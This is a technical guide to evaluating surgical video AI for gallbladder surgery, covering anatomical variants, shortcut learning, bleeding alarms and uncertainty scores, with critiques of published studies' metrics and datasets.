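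3. **Change one small thing.** Take 100 clear frames that contain a metal clip and make copies with the clip painted out. Add the same smoke to both sets, clean them, and have people who don't know which is which look for the clip. If they find it in 70 frames that had one and in 10 that did not, they missed 30 clips and saw 10 that weren't there. Repeating the search on the uncleaned frames separates the effect of the cleaning from that of the smoke.
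4. **Clean a clear frame.** The output should match the input, because the software will also run when there is no smoke.

During surgery, the software also has to process video in real time. The software in Buck's study needs the next two frames to clean each one, which delays the picture by about 67 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. It processed only 16 frames a second, so it could not keep up with the endoscope. A tester should run these checks on the version that is fast enough for the operating room, since a developer may have had to simplify the network to reach that speed.

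## Testing anatomy models on inflamed, scarred and variant anatomy

The edge of a steel grasper is easy to trace, but the cystic duct is usually covered by fat at the start of the operation, and the surgeon learns where it runs by dissecting it. A model that outlines the duct before then is partly inferring the position of tissue the camera can't see, based on how ducts ran in the patients it was trained on.

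### Uncertain edges and disagreeing experts

Models score poorly on thin ducts and arteries even in footage that developers selected for good visibility. Cosma and colleagues reviewed 39 reports on models for gallbladder anatomy and safety. An early landmark detector had an average precision of 0.320 for the common bile duct and 0.074 for the cystic duct. In a later comparison that used a strict form of average precision (averaged over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95), no model reached 25% for the cystic duct, cystic artery or cystic plate.

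Some of this arises because overlap scores penalize thin objects, and some of it comes from the reference masks. In one study of the cystic duct and artery, two annotators' masks had an IoU of 70% with each other (a DSC of roughly 0.82), and the model's masks had an IoU of 65% with the reference (roughly 0.79). When a model agrees with the reference almost as closely as annotators agree with each other, scores against such masks can barely distinguish a better model from one that has copied an annotator's habits.

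Surgeons also disagree about the critical view of safety (CVS). *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) lists agreement for each of its three conditions. In one dataset of 201 videos, annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether two structures entered the gallbladder, 74% on the cystic plate and 68% on whether the hepatocystic triangle was clear. In another study, 12 expert surgeons rated 36 videos. Their agreement on the triangle was 76%, but fell to 41% after correcting for chance.

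The surgeon's own report is an even less reliable reference. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Fernicola, Palomba and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch series of 1,108 patients in which operation notes recorded the critical view of safety (CVS) in 80% of cases, but video reviewers found it in only 10.8%. The reviewers didn't find it in any patient who had a bile duct injury. In *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026) therefore compared both the written notes and an AI platform with the majority verdict of experts. A majority verdict is more reliable than one surgeon's memory, but it can still be wrong about a duct that none of the experts could see.

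### The variants that matter

Variants of the ducts and arteries are common as a group, though each dangerous one is rare. The frequencies below are round textbook figures. Published rates vary widely, partly because dissection, X-ray and MRI detect different variants, so a tester should count variants locally before choosing a sample size.

| Variant | Rough frequency | Likely error by a model trained on the usual layout |
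|---|---|---|
| Cystic duct runs alongside the common duct and joins it low down | 10% | Merges the two ducts, or labels part of the common duct as cystic duct |
| Cystic duct joins the right hepatic duct | 1–2% or less | Labels the right hepatic duct as cystic duct |
| Two cystic arteries | 10% | Leaves the second artery unlabelled |
| Cystic artery crosses in front of the common hepatic duct | 15–20% | Misses the artery, or places the duct beside it instead of behind it |
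| Right posterior duct joins the common hepatic duct low, near the cystic duct | 5% | Labels it as the cystic duct or artery |
| Right posterior duct drains into the cystic duct | 2% or less | Labels the whole branching structure as cystic duct |

The right posterior duct drains the back part of the right side of the liver. In its most common variant, it joins the left hepatic duct high up, where it matters little in gallbladder surgery. When it joins low, it runs through the area the surgeon is clearing and can look like it belongs to the gallbladder. If the surgeon cuts it, part of the liver leaks bile or is left without drainage.

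Variants also complicate the CVS, which requires that two and only two structures enter the gallbladder. A patient with two cystic arteries has three. The correct output is "condition not met" until the surgeon has identified the third structure, but a model that has learned to detect one duct and one artery may detect those two and output "condition met".

### How a model can be confident and wrong

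Most segmentation networks choose from a fixed list of labels. For each pixel the network computes a score for every label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(label i) = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

Suppose a pixel lies on a low right posterior duct, but the model's only labels are cystic duct, cystic artery, common bile duct and background. With scores of 5, 2, 1 and 1, the model gives "cystic duct" a probability of 0.92, because softmax divides all the probability among the listed labels even when the correct one is missing. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if no label fits well and every score drops by 4, the probability is still 0.92.

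Adding a label for the variant has limited benefit because the variant is rare. If 2% of patients have it, and the pattern in a frame is five times as likely in those patients as in everyone else, then the odds that a patient with the pattern has the variant are 5 × 2/98, or about 0.10. That is a probability of 9%. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would give the usual layout a probability of 91%. Its prediction of the usual layout would be right for 91 of every 100 patients with this pattern and wrong for the nine who have the variant.

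Models also learn cues unrelated to tissue. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) studied models that colour safe and dangerous zones for dissection. Their 2,627 images came from 289 operations at 136 institutions, and all but 154 of the images contained an instrument. Since surgeons mostly work in safe areas and point the light there, a network can learn to label areas as safe because they are near the hook or brightly lit.

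To test for the instrument shortcut, the team found 23 short clips in which the tools moved and the tissue hardly did, then compared the model's output on 50 pairs of frames from each. An unbiased model would give nearly the same zones for both frames in a pair. Retraining with tools pasted in random places improved the agreement between paired outputs by 4 percentage points on average and 9 in the worst cases. To test the effect of lighting, they artificially brightened spots in the test images. When the bright spot fell inside the predicted safe zone, up to 5% of the pixels first marked dangerous flipped to safe. Training on randomly lit images cut that to 1.5% without lowering segmentation quality.

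These shortcuts matter most when the surgeon has already made a mistake. If the surgeon mistakes the common duct for the cystic duct and starts dissecting it, the hook and the light are both on the wrong structure, and a biased model is more likely to colour it as safe. Protserov and colleagues raise the same concern about less experienced surgeons. A tester can repeat the frame-pair check on any anatomy model without anatomical masks.

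### Go and No-Go zones

The best-studied zone model is GoNoGoNet. According to Fernicola and colleagues, Madani's team had three surgeons label the training frames with a "Go" zone in the hepatocystic triangle close to the gallbladder, and a "No-Go" zone covering the deeper part of the triangle, the liver hilum and the ligament that carries the main bile duct. A fourth surgeon, a specialist in liver and bile duct surgery, reviewed the labels. The zones therefore reflect expert judgment, and a frame has no single correct boundary.

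In internal cross-validation, the model's F1 score (the same quantity as DSC) was 0.70 for the Go zone and 0.83 for the No-Go zone. On 47 frames from 25 other operations, annotated by six different experts, the scores were 0.58 and 0.80. The model's accuracy was 0.92, but its sensitivity for the Go zone was 0.52, so it missed about half of the area that the experts considered safe to dissect.

The other figures show how that can happen. Corallino and colleagues give a specificity of 0.97. If g is the share of the image inside the experts' Go zone:

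0.52g + 0.97(1 − g) = 0.92, so g ≈ 0.11

A model that marked no Go zone would have an accuracy of about 0.89. GoNoGoNet correctly marked about 5.8% of the image (0.52 × 0.11) and wrongly marked about 2.7% (0.03 × 0.89), so nearly a third of the area it marked as safe lay outside the experts' zone. Some of that excess is harmless, because the experts left tissue between the two zones unlabelled. Corallino and colleagues' table lists a precision of 94%, which doesn't fit these numbers and was probably swapped with the 70% beside it.

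The fall from 0.70 to 0.58 has at least two possible causes. The hospitals and cameras were new to the model, and the new experts may have drawn a larger Go zone than the original annotators did. Scoring each of the six experts against the other five would help to separate these causes. Difficult anatomy is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the validation excluded operations with a poor view of the triangle. The sample is also small enough that chance could account for part of the drop.

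A later network from Protserov's group, also in Corallino and colleagues' table, had almost the same Go-zone F1 score, 0.57, but a sensitivity of 82% and a precision of 48%. More than half of the area it marked as safe was outside the experts' zone. The two tests used different frames, so they aren't directly comparable, but a cautious model and a permissive one can evidently get similar F1 scores. Precision should have its own pass limit for the Go zone, because surgeons may cut where the model marks tissue as safe.

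Khalid's team ran GoNoGoNet on 11 videos of operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Surgeons in the injury videos worked outside the Go zone more often, which suggests that the zones partly reflect where it is safe to operate. However, Cosma and colleagues report that the actions that caused the injuries occurred in No-Go, Go and unmarked tissue, so in some of these patients the overlay would have shown green, the colour for Go, where the injury happened. A registered randomised trial, listed in BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, is designed to show surgeons these overlays during operations.

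### An overlap of 0.959 that did not transfer

Another model in Cosma and colleagues' review achieved a mean IoU of 0.959 on CholecSeg8k, a public set of labelled gallbladder frames. When its developers ran it on private images, it missed large parts of the structures it should have outlined.

The developers had split the public set at random by image, so images from the same operations appeared in both the training and test sets. This leak probably inflated the score. The private images also came from unfamiliar patients and probably from different equipment. Nobody had labelled them, so there is no score to compare with the 0.959 and no way to tell how much of the failure each cause explains. If the model were retrained on the same public data with a split by patient, any drop in its score would be due to the leak. Any further drop on labelled private images would be due to the new setting.

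Splitting data by patient is difficult when several datasets include the same operations. Protserov and colleagues found that four public collections of gallbladder images overlapped with one another and with their own data, and had to discard images to avoid data leakage. A developer who trains on Cholec80 and tests on CholecSeg8k is testing on patients the model has already seen, because CholecSeg8k was made from Cholec80 videos.

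### Scar tissue

Scar makes other structures hard to find because it pulls ducts together, replaces the fat that normally separates them and has the same pale colour as much of the surrounding tissue. Models can also target the scar itself, and one that outlined it could warn the surgeon that further dissection was becoming unsafe.

The scar model described by Cosma and colleagues was developed on 21 operations for acute inflammation and had a DSC of 0.612, equivalent to an IoU of about 0.44. If the predicted and reference masks were the same size, about 39% of each would lie outside the other. Scar shades gradually into healthy tissue, so part of the mismatch is probably disagreement about where to draw the boundary. Twenty-one operations are also very few for a tissue that varies so much. Without a score for agreement between surgeons on the same frames, a reader can't tell whether 0.612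 is poor or close to the best achievable.

Outside experts rated the model's output on 20 operations from other centres 3.98 out of 5 on average. Two expert surgeons also accepted the early landmark detector's landmarks in 22 of 23 videos, although its average precision for the cystic duct was 0.074. Surgeons watching a video tend to accept a mark in roughly the right place, and they may not notice a structure that the model left out. Such ratings are useful for judging whether an overlay is tolerable to look at, but they shouldn't replace a count of missed and swapped ducts.

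### Fluorescence and the duct that is always there

Surgeons can make bile ducts glow under near-infrared light by injecting indocyanine green, a dye that the liver passes into the bile. One team trained a detector on 113 such operations. Its average precision was 0.864 for the common bile duct and 0.698 for the cystic duct. On short clips, its sensitivity for the common bile duct was 99.4%, its accuracy 94.4% and its specificity only 19.4%.

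Cosma and colleagues worked out the counts that these percentages imply:

| | Detector reports a common bile duct | Detector reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Duct visible (468 clips) | 465 | 3 |
| Duct not visible (31 clips) | 25 | 6 |

A program that answered "yes" to every clip would have been right in 468 of 499 (93.8%), and the detector was right in 471. Its accuracy is high almost entirely because most of the clips show the duct. If half of them did not, its accuracy would fall to about 59%. The 31 clips without the duct are also too few to estimate specificity precisely. Even if every clip were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 36%.

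The detector probably saw few images without the duct during training, so reporting one was nearly always correct. In surgery, a false common bile duct label can be dangerous because a surgeon who sees it on another strand of tissue may conclude that the structure under the clip applier can't be the common duct. The test set should include many frames in which the target is absent or covered. These should come from the same operations as the positive frames, so that the detector can't use differences in camera or patient to infer whether the target is visible.

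### Models that judge the critical view

The data for models that assess the CVS are imbalanced in a different way. The SurgSmart system assessed the individual conditions with 79% to 98% accuracy, but only 4.33% of the 431 videos in its application set showed the complete view. A program that always answered "not achieved" would be right about the complete view in 95.7% of those videos.

Two prospective studies, each of 40 planned operations, have the opposite problem. In one, the model and three blinded surgeons agreed that the view was present in all 40 patients, so the study can't show how often the model would confirm a view that was absent. In the other, the model confirmed the view in 33 of the 34 patients in whom the operating surgeons reported it, and in none of the other six. *The digital scalpel*, a 2026 review, notes that inflammation or distorted anatomy had prevented the view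 in those six. They are the most informative patients in either study, but six correct answers are compatible with a true specificity as low as 61%, at which the model would still get all six right about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The study also used the operating surgeons' own reports as the reference standard, and the Dutch series gives good reason to distrust such reports.

Larger and more varied data seem to help. In *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*, Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025) report that 13 international teams improved on the previous best model by up to 17% in assessment performance and by 17% in robustness. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often the best entry was right in a badly inflamed abdomen.

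General models that take in images and answer in words are a newer option. *Sum-of-Checks* (You, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes them as unreliable for judging the CVS and hard to audit, and tries to improve them by splitting each condition into smaller, expert-defined checks. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, a 2026 review, warns that such models may fail on unfamiliar anatomy and that nobody should use their output as a safety alert without verifying it. A model that assumes the usual layout can misidentify the cystic duct in a written answer just as it can in a coloured mask.

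### How often difficult cases were left out

Corallino and colleagues list the exclusion criteria of 25 studies. Sixteen left out some kind of difficult case, such as severe inflammation, bleeding, a poor view, conversion to open surgery or a "bailout" operation, in which the surgeon does not remove the whole gallbladder. Three of these explicitly excluded abnormal anatomy. Eight excluded nothing, although a study of planned operations can contain few difficult cases without excluding any.

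Fernicola and colleagues describe one study that began with 230 videos and kept 95 with mild inflammation, after excluding patients with severe inflammation or abnormal bile ducts. Two of the 25 studies also excluded operations in which the surgeon had X-rayed the ducts, even though those operations have the best independent evidence of where the ducts ran.

Researchers also select individual frames. For *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026) had an expert pick 5 to 25 images with clearly identifiable anatomy from each of 73 videos, leaving out any that were blurred, misted or distorted by droplets. Such images are reasonable for teaching a network what a structure looks like, but a test set chosen this way excludes the frames on which the network would fail.

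Studies that included difficult patients seldom scored them separately. Cosma and colleagues found few reports with planned subgroup results for acute inflammation, severe scarring or anatomical variation, and their review includes no score for a named variant of the ducts or arteries. It is therefore unknown how often current gallbladder models mislabel a low right posterior duct, for example, and this rate can't be inferred from a high average score on ordinary patients.

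Inflammation has established grading scales. Cosma and colleagues recommend the Parkland or Nassar scale and suggest that studies also record whether the inflammation is acute or chronic, the patient's body mass index, earlier procedures on the ducts, and whether the surgeon resorted to a bailout procedure. Testers who record these details can report a result for each grade. One of the 25 studies instead excluded every patient with a Parkland grade of 3 or more out of 5.

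### Finding enough patients with variants

If a model is tested on 150 patients with a variant and doesn't fail on any of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% on its failure rate for that variant. If the variant occurs in 2% of patients, a hospital would need about 7,500 consecutive operations on average to find 150 such patients, and about 8,600 to have a 95% chance of finding them. A unit that removes 500 gallbladders a year would need 15 to 17 years.

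Enriched sampling avoids labelling thousands of ordinary operations. The tester searches imaging reports and operation notes for patients with known variants, then retrieves their videos. But if only 30% of patients have both a saved video and usable imaging of the ducts, finding 150 cases still requires records from about 25,000 operations, which in practice means a group of hospitals.

If the 150 patients are spread evenly over five variants, a test with no failures bounds the failure rate for any single variant only at about 10%. Combinations of a variant with inflammation are even harder to test. If a fifth of patients have acute inflammation and inflammation is unrelated to anatomy, a variant found in 2% of patients occurs together with inflammation in 0.4% of operations, so finding 150 such patients would take about 37,500 operations.

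Patients whose variant ducts are found through selective imaging aren't typical of all patients with variants. *Safety culture in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Visconti-Lopez) recommends selective X-rays of the ducts, and surgeons who follow that advice will mostly take them when they are unsure of the anatomy. A set of variant cases from their hospitals will contain extra inflammation and poor views, so a model's low score on it might have nothing to do with the ducts. Hospitals that image every patient are a better source. If their data isn't available, the tester can match each variant patient with two patients from the same hospital who have the usual layout and the same grade of inflammation, and report the difference in scores between the two groups.

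The enriched set also needs to stay separate from the consecutive one. Suppose a model swaps ducts in 30% of patients with a variant and in 0.5% of everyone else. In a consecutive series with 2% variants, the overall rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 1.1%. That looks tolerable, although more than half of the swaps occur in the 2% of patients with variants. Pooling 150 variant patients with 300 ordinary ones would give a rate of about 10%, which doesn't represent any hospital's practice.

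### Establishing where the ducts ran

The plan for the duct overlay uses later footage or an X-ray to identify each duct. Variant cases may also need MRI or CT.

| Source | What it can settle | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray with contrast in the ducts (cholangiography) | Which ducts join, and where | Shows no arteries, and no duct that the contrast fails to fill |
| MRI of the ducts before surgery | Duct layout, before anyone has moved the tissue | Can miss very thin ducts |
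| CT with contrast in the blood | Course of the larger arteries | Shows normal, narrow ducts poorly |
| Video after full dissection | Which structure in the picture is which | Missing when the surgeon had to stop early |

A radiologist should read the X-rays, because the surgeons in Way's series read few of the abnormal ones correctly. Annotators then have to match the map to the video. During cholangiography, the surgeon usually puts a fine tube into what looks like the cystic duct, and the tube appears in both the video and the X-ray. Starting from the tube, annotators can identify the structures in the late, well-dissected frames and trace them back to earlier frames.

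Sonoda and colleagues used a similar method for a hidden landmark. The upper edge of their alert zone depends on where the gallbladder narrows into the cystic duct, which nobody can see before dissection. Their annotators drew the edge on the early images using images taken after dissection. This works only if the dissection was completed, so it tends to exclude the most scarred patients unless another source shows where the landmark is.

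Some structures will remain unidentified even after annotators review all the imaging and the full video, so the label set needs a "cannot be determined" entry for them. This label should not cover a known duct that is hidden in one frame, since the severity grades already do. Without the label, annotators will choose the most likely answer, which is the usual layout, and the test would then reward a model for assuming the usual layout, the habit it is meant to detect.

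The tester then counts correct labels, wrong labels and abstentions separately. If the reference is "cannot be determined", a confident duct label is unsupported, and the report should give the rate of such labels on its own line. These patients are also excluded from the swap calculation. If 20 of the 150 are excluded, finding no swaps among the other 130 puts an upper bound of 2.3% on the swap rate, so the team should recruit about 20 extra patients.

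Even once a structure's identity is settled, experts will draw its edges differently. If testers keep every annotator's mask, they can compare how much the model differs from each surgeon with how much the surgeons differ from one another. Cosma and colleagues suggest graded or probabilistic labels where the uncertainty is real. These suit the outline of a scarred duct, where a band of plausible edges is more accurate than a single line, but not the question of which duct it is, because that has only one correct answer and the surgeon is about to cut the duct.

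## Testing bleeding models and anatomy recognition through blood

Blood tests two separate abilities in surgical vision models: a bleeding alarm has to detect active bleeding, while an anatomy overlay has to handle tissue covered by blood. If old blood covers the cystic duct, the alarm should stay silent and the duct overlay should show nothing. If a thin jet starts from the cystic artery in a clean field, the alarm should sound at once, but the overlay can continue unchanged. A single score for "performance in blood" conflates these two abilities.

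### What counts as bleeding

Bleeding models predict up to three things: whether there is active bleeding, which pixels show it, and where it comes from. The source is the most useful to know because the surgeon has to put the forceps there. It is also the hardest to find because blood soon covers it.

Studies define bleeding differently. *DBT-Bleed* (Mishra, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts only unintended bleeding from a cut or burn, and treats blood left over from earlier steps as normal. *Machine learning-based detection of electrosurgical device-induced bleeding in laparoscopic videos* (Ribbens, Baltus and colleagues, 2025) counts a bleed only if it began after someone used the electrosurgical device and needed treatment to stop. For SurgBlood, the dataset in *Synergistic Bleeding Region and Point Detection in Laparoscopic Surgical Videos*, surgeons labelled flowing blood but not pools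 or old stains.

Published scores for bleeding models are hard to compare. Magara, Sivarasu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based automated bleeding monitoring in conventional and robot-assisted laparoscopic surgery*, reviewed 21 studies and found accuracies of 78% to 100% but F1 scores of 34% to 90%. One model had an accuracy of 85% but a recall of only 31%. They could not pool the results because some studies counted frames, others pixels and others whole events.

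### Footage that looks like bleeding

Colour alone is a poor guide to bleeding. In *Development of a Deep-Learning Model for Automated Detection and Quantification of Bleeding*, Yoshimizu, Sakai and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 20 spine operations to mark every red area. It reproduced this colour rule almost perfectly, with a Dice similarity coefficient (DSC) of 0.97, but its mean DSC against surgeons' outlines of real bleeding was 0.24 (the abstract gives a median of 0.57). After they retrained it on 350 hand-marked images, 230 of which showed red bone or vessels without bleeding, the median DSC rose to 0.79.

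The retrained model still flagged bleeding in 17 of the 42 evaluations where the surgeon had marked none, a specificity of 60%. Its sensitivity was 93%, but in all nine misses blood covered less than 5% of the view, which is a serious weakness for an alarm because most bleeds start small.

The reference annotations are also less reliable than they look. Five surgeons marked the 60 test images, with a mean pairwise DSC of 0.66, and Yoshimizu and colleagues kept the annotations from the three who agreed most. The researchers also appear to have used the test masks to decide when to stop training, which would inflate the scores.

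A test set for an alarm needs plenty of footage without active bleeding that contains:

- Old pooled blood, including moments when the camera turns towards a pool or an instrument lifts off one. The amount of blood in the picture then jumps although nothing is bleeding.
- Irrigation fluid, which picks up old blood and runs across the tissue, so it has both the colour and the movement of a fresh bleed.
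- Red tissue, such as liver, muscle, vessels and cut bone.
- Smoke over blood. When the smoke clears, an old pool reappears and can look new to a model that compares frames. The test also needs real bleeds that start behind smoke.

The tester should report false alarms separately for each of these, since the remedies differ.

### The main datasets and models

*BleedOrigin* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) labels the start and source of bleeding during endoscopic submucosal dissection, in which a doctor cuts an early tumour from the lining of the gut. *Real-time detection of active bleeding in laparoscopic colectomy using artificial intelligence* (Horita, Hida and colleagues, 2024) draws its data from bowel operations in a nationwide Japanese database.

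| Work | Operations | Labels | Main result | Test in another setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 140 gastric bypasses, several centres | Unintended bleeding, second by second | F1 0.65, recall 0.79 | Pituitary surgery |
| SurgBlood, with the model BlooDet | 42 gallbladder removals | Bleeding region and source point | DSC 0.79; 84% of sources within a 10% tolerance | Animal and gynaecological surgery |
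| Xu and colleagues | 44 dissections, one hospital | First bleeding frame and source point | 97% of onsets within 8 frames; 70% of sources within 100 pixels | None |
| Horita and colleagues | 27 bowel operations, several hospitals | Active bleeding | Average precision 0.57 | None |
| Ribbens and colleagues | 45 hernia repairs, one hospital | New bleeding after device use | Sensitivity 81%, specificity 78% | None |
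| Yoshimizu and colleagues | 23 spine operations, one hospital | Bleeding region | Sensitivity 93%, specificity 60% | None |

BlooDet tracks the bleeding region and its source together, and uses the movement of the background to correct for camera motion. Giving it eight frames instead of two raised the DSC from 0.71 to 0.79, which suggests that movement helps it recognise active bleeding. It placed 84% of source points correctly with a tolerance of 10%, but only 19% with a tolerance of 2%. If the tolerance refers to the width of the picture, and the picture spans 8 cm of tissue, these tolerances are 8 mm and 1.6 mm. An error of 8 mm could easily put the forceps on the wrong vessel.

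SurgBlood's 95 clips come from 42 patients, and its developers split them at random by clip, so the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets. The supplement to *Synergistic Bleeding Region and Point Detection in Laparoscopic Surgical Videos* reports a DSC of 0.84 in the cystic triangle but 0.71 for bleeding vessels, the type of bleeding that most needs an alarm. All the source scores for vessels are multiples of 3.33%, so they probably rest on only 30 frames, or 15 seconds of video at the dataset's two frames a second.

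Without retraining, BlooDet had a DSC of 0.75 on robotic surgery in live animals and 0.56 on gynaecological surgery. The gynaecological set contains single images, so the developers repeated each one eight times to imitate a clip. These clips contained no movement for the model to use, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the different type of surgery.

Mishra and colleagues classified five-minute windows of video as containing a bleed or not. Their method keeps the frames with the most varied shades of red, on the assumption that old blood mostly stays still. The published scores imply about 170 false alarms among the 884 test windows without a bleed. If a new window starts every 200 seconds, that rate gives about 3.5 false alarms per hour.

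On pituitary surgery, which was not in the model's training data, F1 rose to 0.83. Mishra and colleagues suggest that higher resolution and stronger colour contrast may explain the rise. A simpler explanation is that two-thirds of the pituitary windows contained a bleed, so answering "bleeding" every time would have scored 0.80. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, fell from 0.53 to 0.35. The scores imply that the model wrongly flagged bleeding in more than half of the windows that had none.

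The 97% for onset in *BleedOrigin* needs even more caution. Each test clip lasts 150 frames, or five seconds, and the bleeding always starts at frame 120, so a program that always output "120" would score 100%. Xu and colleagues cut up to 60 frames from the start of the training clips so that their network couldn't memorise the onset frame, but they left the test clips whole. Every clip also contains a bleed, and the 98 test clips, from eight patients, include only about six and a half minutes of video before the onset, which is far too little to estimate a false-alarm rate.

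They also scored each stage separately. They gave the source detector the true onset frame and started the tracker from the true source. The tracker stayed within 100 pixels 96% of the time, but in use it would start from the detector's estimate, which was more than 100 pixels off in three clips out of ten.

### Measures that suit an alarm

Frame accuracy tells a surgeon little about an alarm. Four other measures are more useful.

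Delay is the time from the first frame with new blood to the alarm. Two surgeons can find that frame by starting from obvious bleeding and stepping backwards through the video. Missed bleeds should count as infinitely late. Otherwise a model could improve its median delay by missing the slow bleeds that take longest to detect. The tester should also note when the surgeon reacted, because an alarm that sounds after the forceps start moving towards the bleed does not help.

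Detection by severity is the share of bleeding events found at each grade. Suppose a test has 90 slow oozes and 10 brisk bleeds, and the alarm finds 85 of the oozes and 5 of the brisk bleeds. It has found 90% of events but only half of the dangerous ones. Mishra and colleagues had annotators grade the pituitary bleeds by estimated flow on an established scale, but their results don't break detection down by grade. Severe bleeds are rare, so estimates of how often an alarm misses them are very uncertain. An alarm that finds all 10 severe bleeds in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%.

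Localisation error is the distance between the predicted and true bleeding source, preferably in millimetres. If the model gives no point for a visible source, that counts as a failure.

Measuring a bleeding model's false alarms per hour requires footage of whole operations, because clips cut around bleeds leave out most of what the model could mistake for bleeding. If there are no false alarms in T hours, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/T per hour, so showing that the rate is below one per ten hours takes at least 30 hours of footage.

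The hernia study shows that when bleeds are rare, most alarms can be false. Of the 2,623 activations of the device, 21 caused a bleed. The software compared the amount of blood around the instrument tip before and after each activation. It found 17 of the 21 bleeds, but its specificity of 78.1% implies about 570 false alarms, or 34 for each bleed it found and 13 per operation. The reported precision of 4.6% is an average over three rounds of cross-validation, and pooling the rounds gives about 2.9%. Ribbens and colleagues designed the software for reviewing surgical skill after the operation, when false alarms matter less. They also warn that it may miss bleeding in an already bloody field.

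### Requiring several positive frames in a row

An hour of video at 25 frames a second has 90,000 frames, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives 90 false positives an hour. If they are scattered and each one triggers the alarm, the alarm sounds every 40 seconds on average.

An obvious fix is to require several positive frames in a row before the alarm goes off. If errors are independent, the chance of three false positives in a row is 0.001³, so a three-frame rule would cause a false alarm about once in 11,000 hours. It would delay the alarm by at least two frames, or 0.08 seconds.

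Real errors cluster, because whatever misled the model in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose the same 90 false frames consist of 30 isolated frames, six runs of 5 and one run of 30, perhaps while rinse water crosses the view. The table compares the two patterns. It also gives the average wait in a real bleed if the model marks a share q of the bleeding frames, with its misses scattered at random. For k frames in a row, the wait in frames is:

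(1 − qᵏ) / ((1 − q)qᵏ)

The last column uses q = 0.8.

| Positive frames required | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, clustered errors | Average wait in a real bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 90 | 37 | 0.05 seconds |
| 3 | under 0.001 | 7 | 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | practically none | 1 | 1.7 seconds |
| 25 | practically none | 1 | 53 seconds |
| 31 | practically none | 0 | 3.4 minutes |

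Requiring 10 consecutive positive frames instead of 1 removes nearly all the false alarms and delays the alarm by less than two seconds. Removing the last false alarm, which comes from a run of 30 frames, would require 31, making the alarm useless for a brisk bleed. A more forgiving rule, such as 20 positive frames among the last 25, would usually sound the alarm within a second or two, but the run of 30 would still trigger it. Preventing long false runs requires a better model, probably one trained on more look-alikes.

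Misses during a real bleed also cluster, so the waits in the table are only a guide. The tester should save the model's output for every frame and apply each candidate rule to it. As with any other threshold, the tester has to choose the rule using different patients from those in the final test.

### Recognising anatomy through blood

Few studies have tested anatomy recognition during bleeding. Cosma and colleagues describe a landmark detector built for these conditions. It uses a CycleGAN, the type of network that the SegSTRONG-C winners used to add smoke, to generate a blood-free version of the frame. It then combines landmark predictions, giving more weight to those with lower uncertainty.

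The evidence comes from 99 images of 20 patients. Even a detector that failed in none of 20 patients could have a true failure rate of up to 14%. The system processes a frame in 0.06 seconds, or about 17 frames a second, so it would have to skip some frames in video at 25 frames a second. Skipping frames matters less for ducts than for instruments, which move faster.

As with smoke removal, the method can work only where some tissue still shows. A network can learn to reverse the colour change under a thin film of blood, but an opaque pool leaves nothing to recover. CycleGAN training mainly requires that the output look like a clean frame and that a second network be able to turn it back into the bloody original. Almost any plausible tissue could meet both requirements under an opaque pool, so the generator will tend to fill the gap with the anatomy it saw most often in training, which is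 the usual layout of the ducts.

Combining predictions by uncertainty may not catch this. A common method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a detector places a landmark at pixel 100 in the bloody frame, with a standard deviation of 20, and at pixel 160 in the generated frame, with a standard deviation of 5. Weighting each estimate by its inverse variance gives pixel 156, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The estimate from the generated frame gets most of the weight because that frame is sharp, although the generator may have invented the tissue. The result also appears more certain than either estimate because the formula assumes that the two are independent, but both come from the same bloody frame.

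The tester can check this whenever surgeons rinse the field. The tester pairs a bloody frame with the first clear frame after the rinse, and annotators trace the landmarks from the clear frame back to the bloody one. The tester then scores predictions from the original frame, the generated frame and the two combined, along with those of an ordinary detector trained on bloody images. The tester should report results separately for each grade of visibility. At grade 3, where surgeons can't locate the duct, any confident duct landmark is unsupported even if it is in the right place.

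Artificial blood allows a stricter test, in which the tester covers the ducts with the same opaque pool in clean frames from patients with usual and variant anatomy. If the system confidently marks the usual layout in both groups, its output reflects the training set rather than the patient's anatomy.

Any landmarks should appear on the original video, because a surgeon looking at the generated picture would see clean tissue where a vessel may be bleeding.

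## Testing whether the model's uncertainty tracks its errors

The plan for the duct overlay allows it to colour a duct in no more than 5% of the frames where surgeons can't locate one. To stay within that limit, the software needs an uncertainty score that it can use to hide the model's output when it is probably wrong. The tester has to check that score separately from the masks. A model that often fails in smoke but reports high uncertainty whenever it fails can be safer than a more accurate model that gives every prediction the same confidence.

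### How a model produces a confidence value

The cheapest value is the softmax probability, which the network already computes for every pixel. Entropy condenses the probabilities into one measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With two labels, the entropy H is 0 when one label has all the probability and 0.693 when each has half. The software can average H over the predicted duct and its surroundings, because an average over the whole frame would mostly reflect the background.

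Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If the developer leaves it on during use, repeated passes over the same frame give slightly different masks, and their spread measures uncertainty. An ensemble measures the spread across masks from several networks, each trained from a different random start. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?*, a 2025 survey, describes a single-pass alternative called evidential learning, in which the network predicts a distribution over probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities.

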